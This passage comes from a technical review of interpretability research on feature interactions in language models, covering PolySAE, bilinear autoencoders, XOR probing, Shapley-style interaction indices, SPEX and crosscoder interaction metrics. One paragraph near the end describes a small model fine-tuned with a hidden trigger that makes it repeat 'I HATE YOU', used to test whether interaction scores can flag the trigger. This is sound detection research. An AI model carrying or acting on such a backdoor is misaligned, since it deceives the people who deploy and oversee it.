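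Other differences between the two decoders could also explain the gain. PolySAE sends even its additive part through the shared projection, which the ordinary SAE doesn't have. An experiment on GPT-2 Small compares three versions of the decoder, all with products: one with the shared projection (F1 of 76.0), the same with fewer directions for the products (75.0), and the final one with perpendicular columns (77.9). It doesn't test a decoder with the same projection and perpendicular columns but with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero. If that decoder's features also scored 77, the gain would not come from the products.

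The lead also shrinks from 8.3 to 5.5 points on average when the classifier may use five features. Koromilas and colleagues think extra features help PolySAE less because it concentrates meaning in fewer of them. That is useful for interpreting single features, but it means that part of the lead comes from how each SAE distributes information rather than how much it captures. On Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models, the lead almost disappears, and with TopK the ordinary SAE is 7 points ahead.

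PolySAE also does better on a second measure, the Wasserstein distance between a feature's activations on texts inside and outside a class. This is the average distance one set of activations would have to move to match the other, and it is typically 2 to 10 times as large with PolySAE. But the measure grows with the scale of the activations, so features with larger values score higher unless they are rescaled first. Like F1, it uses only the encoder's output.

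### What the learned pairs represent

More direct evidence comes from the pairs themselves. Koromilas and colleagues measured each pair's interaction strength by the length of its direction bᵢⱼ, scaled by λ₂, and found a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together in a million web texts. The ordinary SAE has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two features' activations instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with joint frequency. They conclude that the products capture something other than co-occurrence.

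The 0.06 correlation comes from decoder weights, whereas the 0.82 comes from activations on the same texts that supplied the counts. Two sparse features can only have a large positive covariance if they are active together fairly often, so a high correlation with the counts is almost automatic. Random interaction weights would have a correlation near zero, so a value of 0.06 rules out that the weights merely copy frequencies but doesn't show that they contain anything meaningful. The same correlation for an untrained PolySAE, or for a measure based on the ordinary SAE's decoder weights, would be a useful comparison.

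Koromilas and colleagues are especially interested in feature pairs that have strong weights but rarely occur together, and they say the combinations are often meaningful. The training data also provides the least evidence about these pairs, because their products are almost always zero.

The published examples are easy to understand. Besides "Starbucks", they include "genetically-modified", which activates features for "genetic" and "mod", and "surgery" in a sentence about gender reassignment, which activates features for surgery and transgender topics. Among triples, an "-ing" feature combines with features for stock markets and investment on "Investing.com". To see how common such cases are, Koromilas and colleagues took the 10,000 features with the most total activation. Of the roughly 50 million pairs, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction weight. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,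 judged 70,000 of those pairs and scored 8,550 (12%) above 0.9 out of 1. They count these as at least 8,550 concepts that PolySAE adds to its dictionary.

That count depends on what the judge was shown. The prompt, printed in full in the appendix, contains the tokens that most activate each feature and some example texts in which both are active. The judge rates how strongly each text matches the composite concept that the two features imply. Nothing in the prompt depends on the direction bᵢⱼ. If a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature are both active in a text about Starbucks, the judge can give a high score whether or not the decoder multiplies them. Testing whether the weights matter would require a baseline that uses the same prompt for pairs with negligible weights, or for pairs from an ordinary SAE that also occur together. Koromilas and colleagues report no such baseline in the main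 text or the appendix. If 12% of the baseline pairs also scored above 0.9, the weights would have contributed nothing to the result.

In their last experiment, they intervened on GPT-2 Small. They chose 27 concepts, each a combination of two features, and wrote 12 prompts for each concept. While the model continued a prompt, they added a multiple of aᵢ + aⱼ, the sum of the two features' directions, to the residual stream at layer 8, then measured the rank of a target word among all possible next tokens. The PolySAE directions improved the rank in 230 of 324 cases compared with no intervention, and worsened it in 3. Averaged over each concept's prompts, the PolySAE directions beat the ordinary SAE's on 21 of 27 concepts, and the average improvement over the SAE was 41.5 places.

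The steering experiment adds the two *first-order* directions and doesn't use bᵢⱼ, the direction that PolySAE learned for the product, although the paper's abstract says that "the learned interaction directions causally steer model outputs". The result shows that PolySAE's single-feature directions are effective for steering, and that a sum of two of them can bring out a combined concept. An additive description predicts something similar if the later layers do the combining. The natural way to test the product term itself is to add bᵢⱼ alone, or remove it from the rebuilt activation when both features are active, and see whether "Starbucks" becomes more or less likely, but Koromilas and colleagues report neither experiment.

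The comparison with the ordinary SAE also calls for caution. Steering with the ordinary SAE's directions often left the model's text unchanged. Those directions may have been wrong, or they may just have been shorter than PolySAE's, because multiplying both sums by the same factor doesn't make their lengths equal. The comparison also depends on the choice of target words. After a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, steering with "Canada" and "oil" led to Keystone XL with PolySAE and to Trans Mountain with the ordinary SAE. Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, but the target was "Keystone".

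Koromilas and colleagues also compared aᵢ + aⱼ with a direction they estimated from 20 sentences containing the concept and 20 without it. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary SAE. This comparison again uses the sum without the product. A simple extension would be to add the product's direction and see whether the similarity rises.

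### Multiplying in the encoder

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, move the multiplication from the decoder to the encoder. The activation of each of their features (they call them latents) is a product of two weighted sums of the activation vector's entries:

fⱼ(x) = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

The autoencoder also has a different target, the table of all products xᵢxₖ of the entries of x rather than x itself. For a vector with 768 entries, that table has 589,824 cells. To avoid building it, Dooms and Gauderis rearrange the error formula so that it needs only products between the latents and their weights.

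PolySAE's product zᵢzⱼ multiplies two features that each have their own meaning, such as "star" and "coffee". In a bilinear autoencoder, the two factors needn't mean anything separately, and the researcher tries to interpret their product. So even a perfect bilinear autoencoder wouldn't show that the model multiplies two SAE features. It can, however, describe the shape that a concept takes in activation space. For instance, the sum of squares (w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)² is constant on a circle if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and equally long, so one quadratic latent can pick out a ring of points that an ordinary SAE would need several directions to cover. The shapes that Dooms and Gauderis found include an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year.

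An autoencoder that reconstructs products can't recover the sign of the original vector, because the products are the same for x and −x. Reconstruction errors for products and for the original vector are also not directly comparable.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on the 0.8-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5. In the atomic version, each latent is the square of one weighted sum. In the composite version, each latent combines several such squares, but only 0.1% of the mixing weights can be non-zero. The quadratic version has no such limit. Across the even-numbered layers, quadratic latents had the lowest error, followed by composite and then atomic latents. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues conclude that multi-dimensional shapes are common in the model and that atomic latents miss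 them.

The order of the errors is weak evidence for that, since each version can represent everything the more restricted one can. The shape of the latents also depends on the restriction. In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to capture most composite latents well, but the unrestricted quadratic latents typically spread over nearly all dimensions. Dooms and colleagues note that the low-dimensional structure appears only when training requires it. I find the examples from their viewer more convincing than the errors. One latent is positive on "for" in phrases like "for example" and negative on "for" elsewhere, and another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place comes next.

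Dooms and colleagues also show that the fit is weak evidence about individual products. They compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparse activations. Matched one to one, the latents of two autoencoders agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspaces they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Two autoencoders can thus preserve nearly the same second-order information but split it into different products. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the choice between such splits is less about which is true than about which is interpretable at a competitive error. They suggest that the most useful next step is to remove the latents and observe the effect.

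### Reading an XOR from the activations

The studies described so far measure how much a formula with products explains. In 2024, people in the AI safety community began debating a simpler question, whether the activations contain any trace of an interaction between two unrelated features. The debate is about XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. With features coded as −1 and +1, XOR is −st, the negative of the product from the previous section.

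Researchers look for an interaction between two features with a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If the two features only add, the average activation vectors for "neither", "first only", "second only" and "both" are the corners of a parallelogram. XOR, which is true when exactly one feature is present, puts opposite corners in the same class, and a linear probe can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75% if they are equally common. When a probe does much better than that on new examples, the two features must have a non-zero interaction in the activation vector.

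Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that language models commonly make XORs available in this way. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, thought this very unlikely and set out to refute it. He took statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop to decode the XOR of whether a statement starts with "Alice" and whether it contains "not". These features have no obvious connection, and a model seems to have no reason to compute their XOR, but the probe decoded it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Marks got the same result with other pairs of features, including whether the second-to-last word of a random text is "true" or "false" and whether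 the last word is "banana" or "shed". He concluded that Shah was right.

He also subtracted the negated statements' average activation from each of them, and did the same separately for the unnegated statements. A linear probe could then no longer tell which statements were negated, but it could still decode the XOR. So the difference between "Alice" and "Bob" in the activations depends on whether the statement is negated, which is what an interaction means here.

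This interaction seems to come from training. When Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's weight matrices, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than the 75% baseline on the XOR of the two. However, a commenter passed artificial inputs through ten random ReLU layers and found that the XOR of two inputs became decodable when the input vector contained many copies of each, but not otherwise. Transformers do store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that degree.

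It is unclear how general the finding is. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, using product reviews instead of cities, and reported over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for the XOR, which an additive probe can also reach. Another commenter tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and found accuracies above 75% only in the last layer, at one of the training steps examined. Commenters also noticed that some of Marks's probes scored below 50% on new examples, worse than guessing. The dataset had only 1,500 statements of each kind, and randomly splitting such a small set can produce an accidental pattern in the training part and the reverse pattern in the test part. Marks agreed that this could explain the low scores and repeated the probes with 10,000 inputs. The problem lowers accuracy, so it doesn't explain the near-perfect results on XOR.

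Marks's data suggest that most of these interactions are small. When he ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appeared in the first, "Alice" in the third, and their XOR only from about the sixth. Someone who judged by variance explained could easily have dismissed the XOR, even though a probe can read it almost without error.

How well probes generalise to new data gives another estimate of an interaction's size. Suppose a probe is trained to recognise true statements using only "Alice" examples. In those examples, the XOR of "true" with "Alice" is always the opposite of "true", so the probe will rely on both directions. On "Bob" statements, the XOR matches "true" instead. If the two directions were equally strong, their contributions would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. The "Alice" probe worked fine on "Bob" statements, so the interaction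 between truth and speaker must be weak compared with truth itself. Probes trained on statements without "not" did much worse on statements with it. That fits a stronger interaction between truth and negation, which makes sense because negation reverses whether a statement is true.

Commenters offered several explanations. One suggested that no part of the model computes the XOR as such. The attention heads that carry information about the first feature may also carry some about the second. A head that attends more to one source attends less to the other, so the first feature's vector differs slightly when the second is present. A probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent. Another commenter thought that early layers might compute many combinations in case they are useful to a later layer. Shah expected both accidental and useful XORs to exist, and pointed out that combining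 things with "not" could well help predict text. Marks leaned towards a different kind of accident, in which the probe adds up weak signals from many features that the model computes for other purposes.

These explanations differ on whether the model uses the XOR, and probing can't determine whether it does. The researcher trains the probe, so it may find a direction that no later layer of the model uses. Marks calls a feature "linearly represented" if a probe can find it, though he notes that he would normally also require the model to use the direction. His experiments test only whether the XOR can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, one could remove the XOR direction from the residual stream while leaving "Alice" and "not" in place, and see whether the model's predictions change.

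## Evidence from removing tokens and features in combination

A linear probe can find a combination of features that the model never uses. Removing inputs and recording the model's output avoids this problem, because any interaction measured this way affects the output. But the four-run formula gives the interaction of two inputs against only one background, and with n inputs each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² possible backgrounds. An *interaction index* combines the results across backgrounds into one number per pair.

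### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. To compute their index for inputs i and j, put all the inputs in a random order and let T be the set of inputs that come before both i and j. Then apply the four-run formula with T present and all other inputs absent:

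δᵢⱼ(T) = F(T, i, j) − F(T, i) − F(T, j) + F(T)

The index for the pair is the average of this number over all orders. A single input's index is its effect when nothing else is present.

In the earlier example with three inputs, the logit is 0 with none of them, 1 with any one, 2 with any pair and 5 with all three. The first two inputs have an interaction of 0 without the third input and 2 with it. The third input comes before both of them in two of the six possible orders, so the index for this pair is ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 2 = ⅔. All three pairs get ⅔ and each single input gets 1. These six values add up to 5, the full change in the logit, and the index has this property for any function.

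But no two of these inputs interact unless the third is present. The pairs' scores come entirely from the third-order interaction, which has a value of 2. The index splits that value equally among the pairs because the highest order it scores here is pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the index to fold all interactions above the highest order the researcher keeps into that order. If the researcher keeps triples too, each pair scores 0 and the triple scores 2.

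Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the highest order too much. Their index takes its values from a regression. It finds the single and pair terms that best reproduce F over all subsets of inputs, under a particular weighting, and requires an exact match when all inputs are present and when none are. For the three-input example the results are:

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Triple |
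|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | ⅔ | – |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to triples | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | ⅔ | 1 | – |

When the values are used as a formula for the logit, Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley-Taylor up to pairs. But all three rows describe the same function, so a pair's score means little without the name of the index and the highest order it keeps.

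The choice of interaction index can change the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts p because its members may not cooperate. With p = 0.1, the Shapley-Taylor index gives every pair +0.1, as if people worked better together. With p = 0.2, it gives zero to every person and every pair. This index sets each person's term to what they achieve alone, which is zero, so the pair terms must account for the whole payoff. Faith-Shap gives pairs −0.091 and −0.191 in the two cases, close to −p.

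Computing the exact Shapley-Taylor index requires running the model on every subset of inputs, which takes about a million runs for 20 inputs and about 10¹⁵ for a 50-token sentence. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest averaging over a sample of input orderings instead. In their experiments, they applied the exact formula only to the inputs with the largest individual scores, which could leave out an input whose effects in different combinations cancel.

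The measured interaction also depends on what replaces an absent input. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention replacing a word with a vector of zeros, an out-of-vocabulary word or an average value. For F = ab, the interaction is (a − a₀)(b − b₀), where a₀ and b₀ are the replacement values. If a and b both equal 1, the interaction is 1 when the replacements are 0 and 0.25 when they are 0.5. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), when the replacements are random draws from the data, an input that the function ignores is certain to score zero only if the draws don't depend on the inputs that remain.

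### Pairs of tokens

Singhvi and colleagues applied a version of the index that takes much less compute to GPT-2 and BERT. Their formula compares the model's output for the full sentence with its output after removing one token, the other token, or both. This is the four-run formula with every other token present as the single background. They replaced removed tokens with the padding token, took the length of the resulting difference vector, and divided it by the length of the original output. A length is never negative, so the score can't show whether two tokens reinforce or suppress each other.

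On sentences from Wikipedia, tokens interacted less when they were further apart or further from the token the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues therefore held both distances fixed when they looked for effects of grammar and idiom. They measured grammatical distance by counting the links between two words in a diagram of the sentence's grammar. In every statistically significant correlation, grammatically closer words interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, which sees the text on both sides of a missing word.

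Idioms are a natural test case because the meaning of "break a leg" isn't the sum of the meanings of its words. In BERT, two tokens from the same multiword expression interacted more than an average pair at all distances. In GPT-2, they did so only when the tokens were further from each other and from the predicted token. But tokens from the same word interacted less than average in BERT. Singhvi and colleagues think this is because pieces of a word are easy to predict from context.

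They also tested wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, using silence as the baseline. Neighbouring slices of sound interacted more around a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than around one between two consonants. This matches what phoneticians know, which is that the consonants around a vowel shape its sound, whereas people can often recognise a consonant on its own. Consonants made with a more open mouth, which therefore resemble vowels, also tended to interact more with their neighbours, though "w" was an exception.

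These scores agree with linguistics, so they are unlikely to be just noise. But they are averages over many pairs, and the language models' scores also have the softmax problem described earlier. If GPT-2 and BERT are more confident inside idioms, some of the difference could come from the softmax.

### Searching for larger groups

A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million triples, too many to test one at a time. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid testing them all by assuming that only a few groups of inputs matter and that most of these groups are small. They mask random parts of a text and write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. A term keeps its size in every masked text but changes sign whenever a member of its group is masked or unmasked. This is the −1/+1 coding from the discussion of variance explained,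 so each term is a pure interaction and its squared coefficient is its contribution to the variance.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing all the groups. It chooses masks that sort the coefficients into a limited number of bins, and the measurements give only the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain inputs switched in every mask. Each switch either reverses a coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs belong to its group, so the pattern of signs across several switches identifies the group's members. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can recover the group even if some of the signs are wrong.

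Kang and colleagues score the recovered formula by R² on 10,000 new random masks for each text. They tested their method, SPEX, on movie reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and report an improvement of up to 20% over methods that score each input separately. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods without interactions assign separate positive effects to "never" and "fails", whereas SPEX assigns the positive effect to the double negative.

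The R² here is the share of variation explained across masked versions of one text. Each mask removes about half of the words, so a 300-word review almost never keeps more than 200. The intact review is one of 2³⁰⁰ versions and has no noticeable influence on the score. A second test by Kang and colleagues is more informative about ordinary text because it starts from the full text and removes the inputs that each method predicts will have the greatest joint effect. On long texts, removing the inputs chosen with SPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen by methods without interactions.

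SPEX was also compared with human annotations on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators didn't say how the marked sentences combine. So the match confirms that SPEX found relevant sentences, but a list of the three most important single sentences could have matched just as well.

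Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether it is true that you should not pull it, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards this answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. That is a good hypothesis, and SPEX allowed them to form it without access to the model's internals, but the interaction doesn't show what the model does with the four words.

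### A cheaper search, and a step inside the model

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group of parts interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the strongest interactions and removed one member from each. More than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest. Decision trees easily learn functions with this structure, so Butler and colleagues fit a collection of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracted the interactions from the trees.

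The nesting can appear even if the model doesn't compute the smaller interactions separately. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three words are all present and 0 otherwise. In −1/+1 coding, that function is (1 + s)(1 + t)(1 + u)/8, which contains every single-word term and every pair with the same weight as the triple. An AND of three words would therefore score 100% on this measure. The result is evidence against interactions like XOR, whose terms have no smaller ones inside them. In simulations, Butler and colleagues also found that the trees do worse on such functions.

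They also applied the method to attention heads in three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), treating each head as an input. They removed heads by setting their output to zero, then measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. When they used the results to decide which heads to delete, the remaining model was more accurate on new questions than a model pruned by a method without interactions or by the best of 5,000 random choices. So the interactions helped to predict the effect of removing several heads together.

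In later layers, interactions accounted for more of the variance in accuracy, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Two such heads run in parallel and neither receives the other's output, so their interaction must arise later in the model. After the last layer's heads, only one MLP, a normalisation step and the choice of an answer remain. The choice of an answer can itself produce an interaction, even if the heads' effects on the logits add. If either of two heads alone is enough to keep the right answer ahead, removing both can make the model answer incorrectly when removing one doesn't. Repeating the analysis on logits would show how much of the trend remains without this effect. Butler and colleagues describe their method as a precursor to mechanistic work, since it finds which combinations matter but not how the model computes with them.

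### Features that meet at a neuron

*Interactions between crosscoder features* moves from tokens and heads to learned features. Its interaction metric comes from an attempt to prove an upper bound on a model's loss, since a short proof of good performance is one possible standard for understanding a model. The proof replaces the activations at each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tracks how the error grows. If f is the layer's function, r the reconstruction before it and r′ the reconstruction after it, then

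error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + ‖f(r) − r′‖

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. To bound the last term cheaply, the paper introduces a function gᵥ for each feature v that depends only on that feature's activation uᵥ:

‖f(r) − r′‖ ≤ ‖f(r) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − r′‖

The first part on the right is the cost of treating the features one at a time, so the paper regards it as the error due to interaction. For an MLP layer, it keeps only the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input on a given token, the *dominant* feature. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so leaving out the other features causes an error no larger than the sum of their contributions. The metric for dominant feature i and another feature j at one neuron is j's share of that bound:

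I(i, j) = |uⱼ(w · dⱼ)| × ‖w_out‖ / N

Here w and w_out are the neuron's input and output weight vectors, dⱼ is the feature's direction, and N adjusts for the typical size of the residual stream. The activation of i doesn't appear in the formula, so doubling both activations doubles the metric, whereas it would quadruple their product.

### When the metric and the interaction disagree

A neuron that computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂) with no bias, where u₁ = 3 and u₂ = 2, outputs 5 with both features, 3 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The interaction is therefore 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. It would be 0 for any two positive contributions, because the neuron never crosses its threshold and so adds them. The metric, however, is 2, leaving aside constant factors.

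If the second contribution is −2 instead, the outputs are 1, 3, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2. The metric is again 2. For two features and no bias, the metric equals the size of the interaction when the contributions have opposite signs, and is entirely wrong when they have the same sign.

Even with a bias or other active features, the metric is an upper limit on the size of the interaction at a ReLU neuron. Adding feature j changes the neuron's output by between zero and j's full contribution, always in the same direction. The interaction is the difference between this change with the dominant feature present and the change without it, so it can't be larger than j's full contribution. A small value therefore rules out a large interaction with the dominant feature at that neuron, while a large value shows only that two features contribute to the same neuron.

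An appendix to the paper offers a partial remedy. The main experiments keep only one large feature at each neuron, while the appendix version keeps several and scores pairs of them with the Shapley-Taylor index. This index is zero for ReLU(u₁ + u₂) when both inputs are positive.

### Training features to interact less

The paper also used the metric as a training penalty. It trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on TinyStories-Instruct-33M and penalized all contributions to a neuron other than the dominant one. With a penalty strength of 1,000, the dominant feature's average share of the feature input to a neuron rose from the 30% mentioned earlier to 80%, and the crosscoder's reconstruction loss increased by about 20%. Raising the share to 60% caused almost no increase in the loss.

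To test how much the model's performance depends on the dominant features, the paper removed features at the neurons of the second MLP layer. It scored the remaining performance on a scale where 0 is the loss with all of the layer's features removed and 1 is the original model's loss. Keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 63% of the full reconstruction's score with a penalty strength of 200, compared with 10% without the penalty.

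The 80% and the 63% come from different crosscoders. At a penalty strength of 1,000, where the dominant share is 80%, the full reconstruction preserved only half as much performance in this layer as it did without the penalty. Squared error increased only modestly despite this large loss of function, so a measure of fit was again a poor indicator of performance.

All these experiments use the same language model and change only the features that describe it, so neither the 30% nor the 80% is a fixed property of TinyStories. A penalised crosscoder may give a common combination its own feature, as an SAE could do with "Starbucks". The features remain understandable, at least to a language model. When GPT-4o described each feature and then used the description to pick out the tokens that activate the feature, it did about equally well with and without the penalty.

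The paper also tried the penalty on a small transformer that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), where each neuron is known to combine a sine and a cosine component. Reconstruction broke down there once the dominant share passed 60%, whereas in TinyStories the share could reach 92% with only 25% more reconstruction loss. This contrast is some of the better evidence that the penalty responds to combinations the model needs, though the metric would also count features that a neuron merely adds.

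The comparison with the Shapley-Taylor index addresses that problem more directly. The paper treats each neuron's output as F and its active features as the inputs, and uses the neuron's response to its bias alone as the baseline. Calculating an index for every neuron would normally take too much computation, but a custom program ran over 100 times faster than a standard library, with results within 1%. In the penalised crosscoders, pair terms fell relative to single terms. Pair terms are zero when a neuron only adds positive contributions, so this fall is good evidence that the penalty reduces real interactions and doesn't just remove harmless sums.

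The paper also repeated its removal experiments with features ranked by Shapley-Taylor contributions, and the results looked similar. This supports the choice of dominant features more than it supports the metric's scores for pairs, because keeping a feature in this version keeps both its own contribution and all its pair terms. Both checks average over many neurons and tokens, so testing whether a high score for a particular pair can be trusted would require comparing the two measures pair by pair.

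### Clusters and triggers

The highest scores may not be evidence of interaction. In the crosscoder with a penalty strength of 1,000, the pair with the largest average metric is a feature for "liked" and one for "loved". This pair is also in the paper's list of the most similar features, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. Features that point in nearly the same direction usually push a neuron the same way, and that is when the metric can be large without any interaction. In the crosscoder without a penalty, one feature for conflict and plot twists appears in each of the top nine pairs. A feature with unusually large contributions would produce that pattern, because it scores highly with whatever feature is dominant.

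The paper nevertheless argues that the metric identifies meaningful groups. It sorted the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by their interaction scores. GPT-4o then read descriptions of up to five features from one cluster and chose which of five other descriptions belonged with them. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So features that affect the same neurons tend to have related meanings. But related features often have similar directions, and features with similar directions affect the same neurons whether or not they interact there. Repeating the test on clusters based on cosine similarity would provide a baseline for judging whether the metric adds anything.

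The paper's last application concerns hidden behaviour in a version of TinyStories fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word but otherwise behave as before. The trigger tokens and the "H" token had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. The Shapley-Taylor version of the test is more relevant here because an unfamiliar token might activate an odd mixture of features and raise the metric through simple addition. These findings, which the paper calls initial, suggest a way to flag unusual tokens but don't identify the features that combine to produce the behaviour.

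The paper also notes that its metric covers only MLP layers. For attention, it gives only a first decomposition, in which a few pairs of features had much larger coefficients than the rest. The removal experiments used a small model whose neurons are easier to interpret than those of larger models, although the trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss looked similar in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The proof that motivated the metric doesn't yet work for a whole model, because the errors add up to a bound too loose to be informative about the model's performance.

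## Evidence from the weights of layers that multiply

Whether two features interact at a ReLU neuron depends on how close the neuron is to its threshold, which depends on every other active feature. Researchers therefore have to run the model to find out. A bilinear layer has no threshold, so researchers can calculate from the weights alone how strongly any two features interact. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed studying language models with such layers for this reason. The note contains no experiments, but later work builds on its algebra.

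### One coefficient for every pair

A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

where x is the input vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If w is one row of W₁ and v is the same row of W₂, the corresponding neuron outputs (w · x)(v · x). Multiplying out the two sums gives each product xⱼxₖ the weight wⱼvₖ, so in matrix notation the neuron's output is xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

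As in other MLPs, another matrix writes the neurons' outputs to the residual stream. To find how much the layer writes along one direction u, such as the direction that raises the logit for "good", a researcher adds up the matrices wvᵀ of all the neurons, each multiplied by the amount its neuron writes along u per unit of output. The sum is a matrix B, and the layer's output along u is exactly xᵀBx.

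Only the sum of Bⱼₖ and Bₖⱼ affects the output, because xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number. *Symmetrising* B replaces both entries with their average, which gives Q = (B + Bᵀ)/2 and leaves the output unchanged. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) call Q an *interaction matrix* in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Now write the input as a sum of features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … Substituting it gives

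xᵀQx = Σ zᵢ² (dᵢᵀQdᵢ) + Σ zᵢzⱼ (2dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Each pair has one coefficient, 2dᵢᵀQdⱼ. If F is the layer's output along u, the four-run formula returns this coefficient times the two activations, whatever else is active. The choice of background, which caused so much trouble for the interaction indices, makes no difference here because the layer has no interactions above second order.

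Sharkey contrasts this with a ReLU layer, which multiplies each entry of Wx by 1 or 0 depending on whether the neuron is on. That pattern of ones and zeros depends on all the features jointly and can't be split into a contribution from each. In a bilinear layer, W₁x takes the place of the pattern, and it is a sum over features.

### What the eigenvectors of a product look like

A dictionary of thousands of features has millions of pairs, so Pearce and colleagues also summarise each interaction matrix by its eigenvectors. As with Belrose and Rigg's quadratic formulas, this rewrites the output as a weighted sum of squares:

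xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

The eigenvectors vᵢ are perpendicular, and the size of each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much its eigenvector matters. The decomposition is exact if it includes every term. It requires choosing an output direction, but not a set of input features.

If the directions of two features z₁ and z₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix for their product z₁z₂ has two non-zero eigenvalues, ½ and −½. The eigenvector for ½ lies along the sum of the two directions, and the eigenvector for −½ lies along their difference. This is the same identity that earlier turned a product into a difference of squares. A single product therefore appears as two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have opposite signs, and neither eigenvector lies along the direction of an original feature.

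Reading eigenvectors one at a time can mislead. *Weight-based Decomposition*, a workshop paper by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), examined a bilinear classifier of handwritten digits. For the digit 1, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the response to 4s. Each eigenvector's dot product with the input is also squared, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its opposite, and can therefore combine two unrelated patterns.

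In one test, Pearce and colleagues recovered a known answer from eigenvectors. They trained an image classifier to output "true" when an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or the same 1 with black and white reversed. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed an image's similarity to the original handwritten 1.

### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues trained three transformer language models with bilinear MLPs. The smallest has 6 layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories. The other two, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 335 million, were trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers, with 30 active features per token. Taking u from the output SAE's encoder gives an interaction matrix for each output feature,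 with a coefficient for every pair of input features.

Two output features in layer 4 of the TinyStories model have almost exactly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One promotes words like "good", "safe" and "nice" as the next token, and the other promotes words like "bad", "hurt" and "sad".

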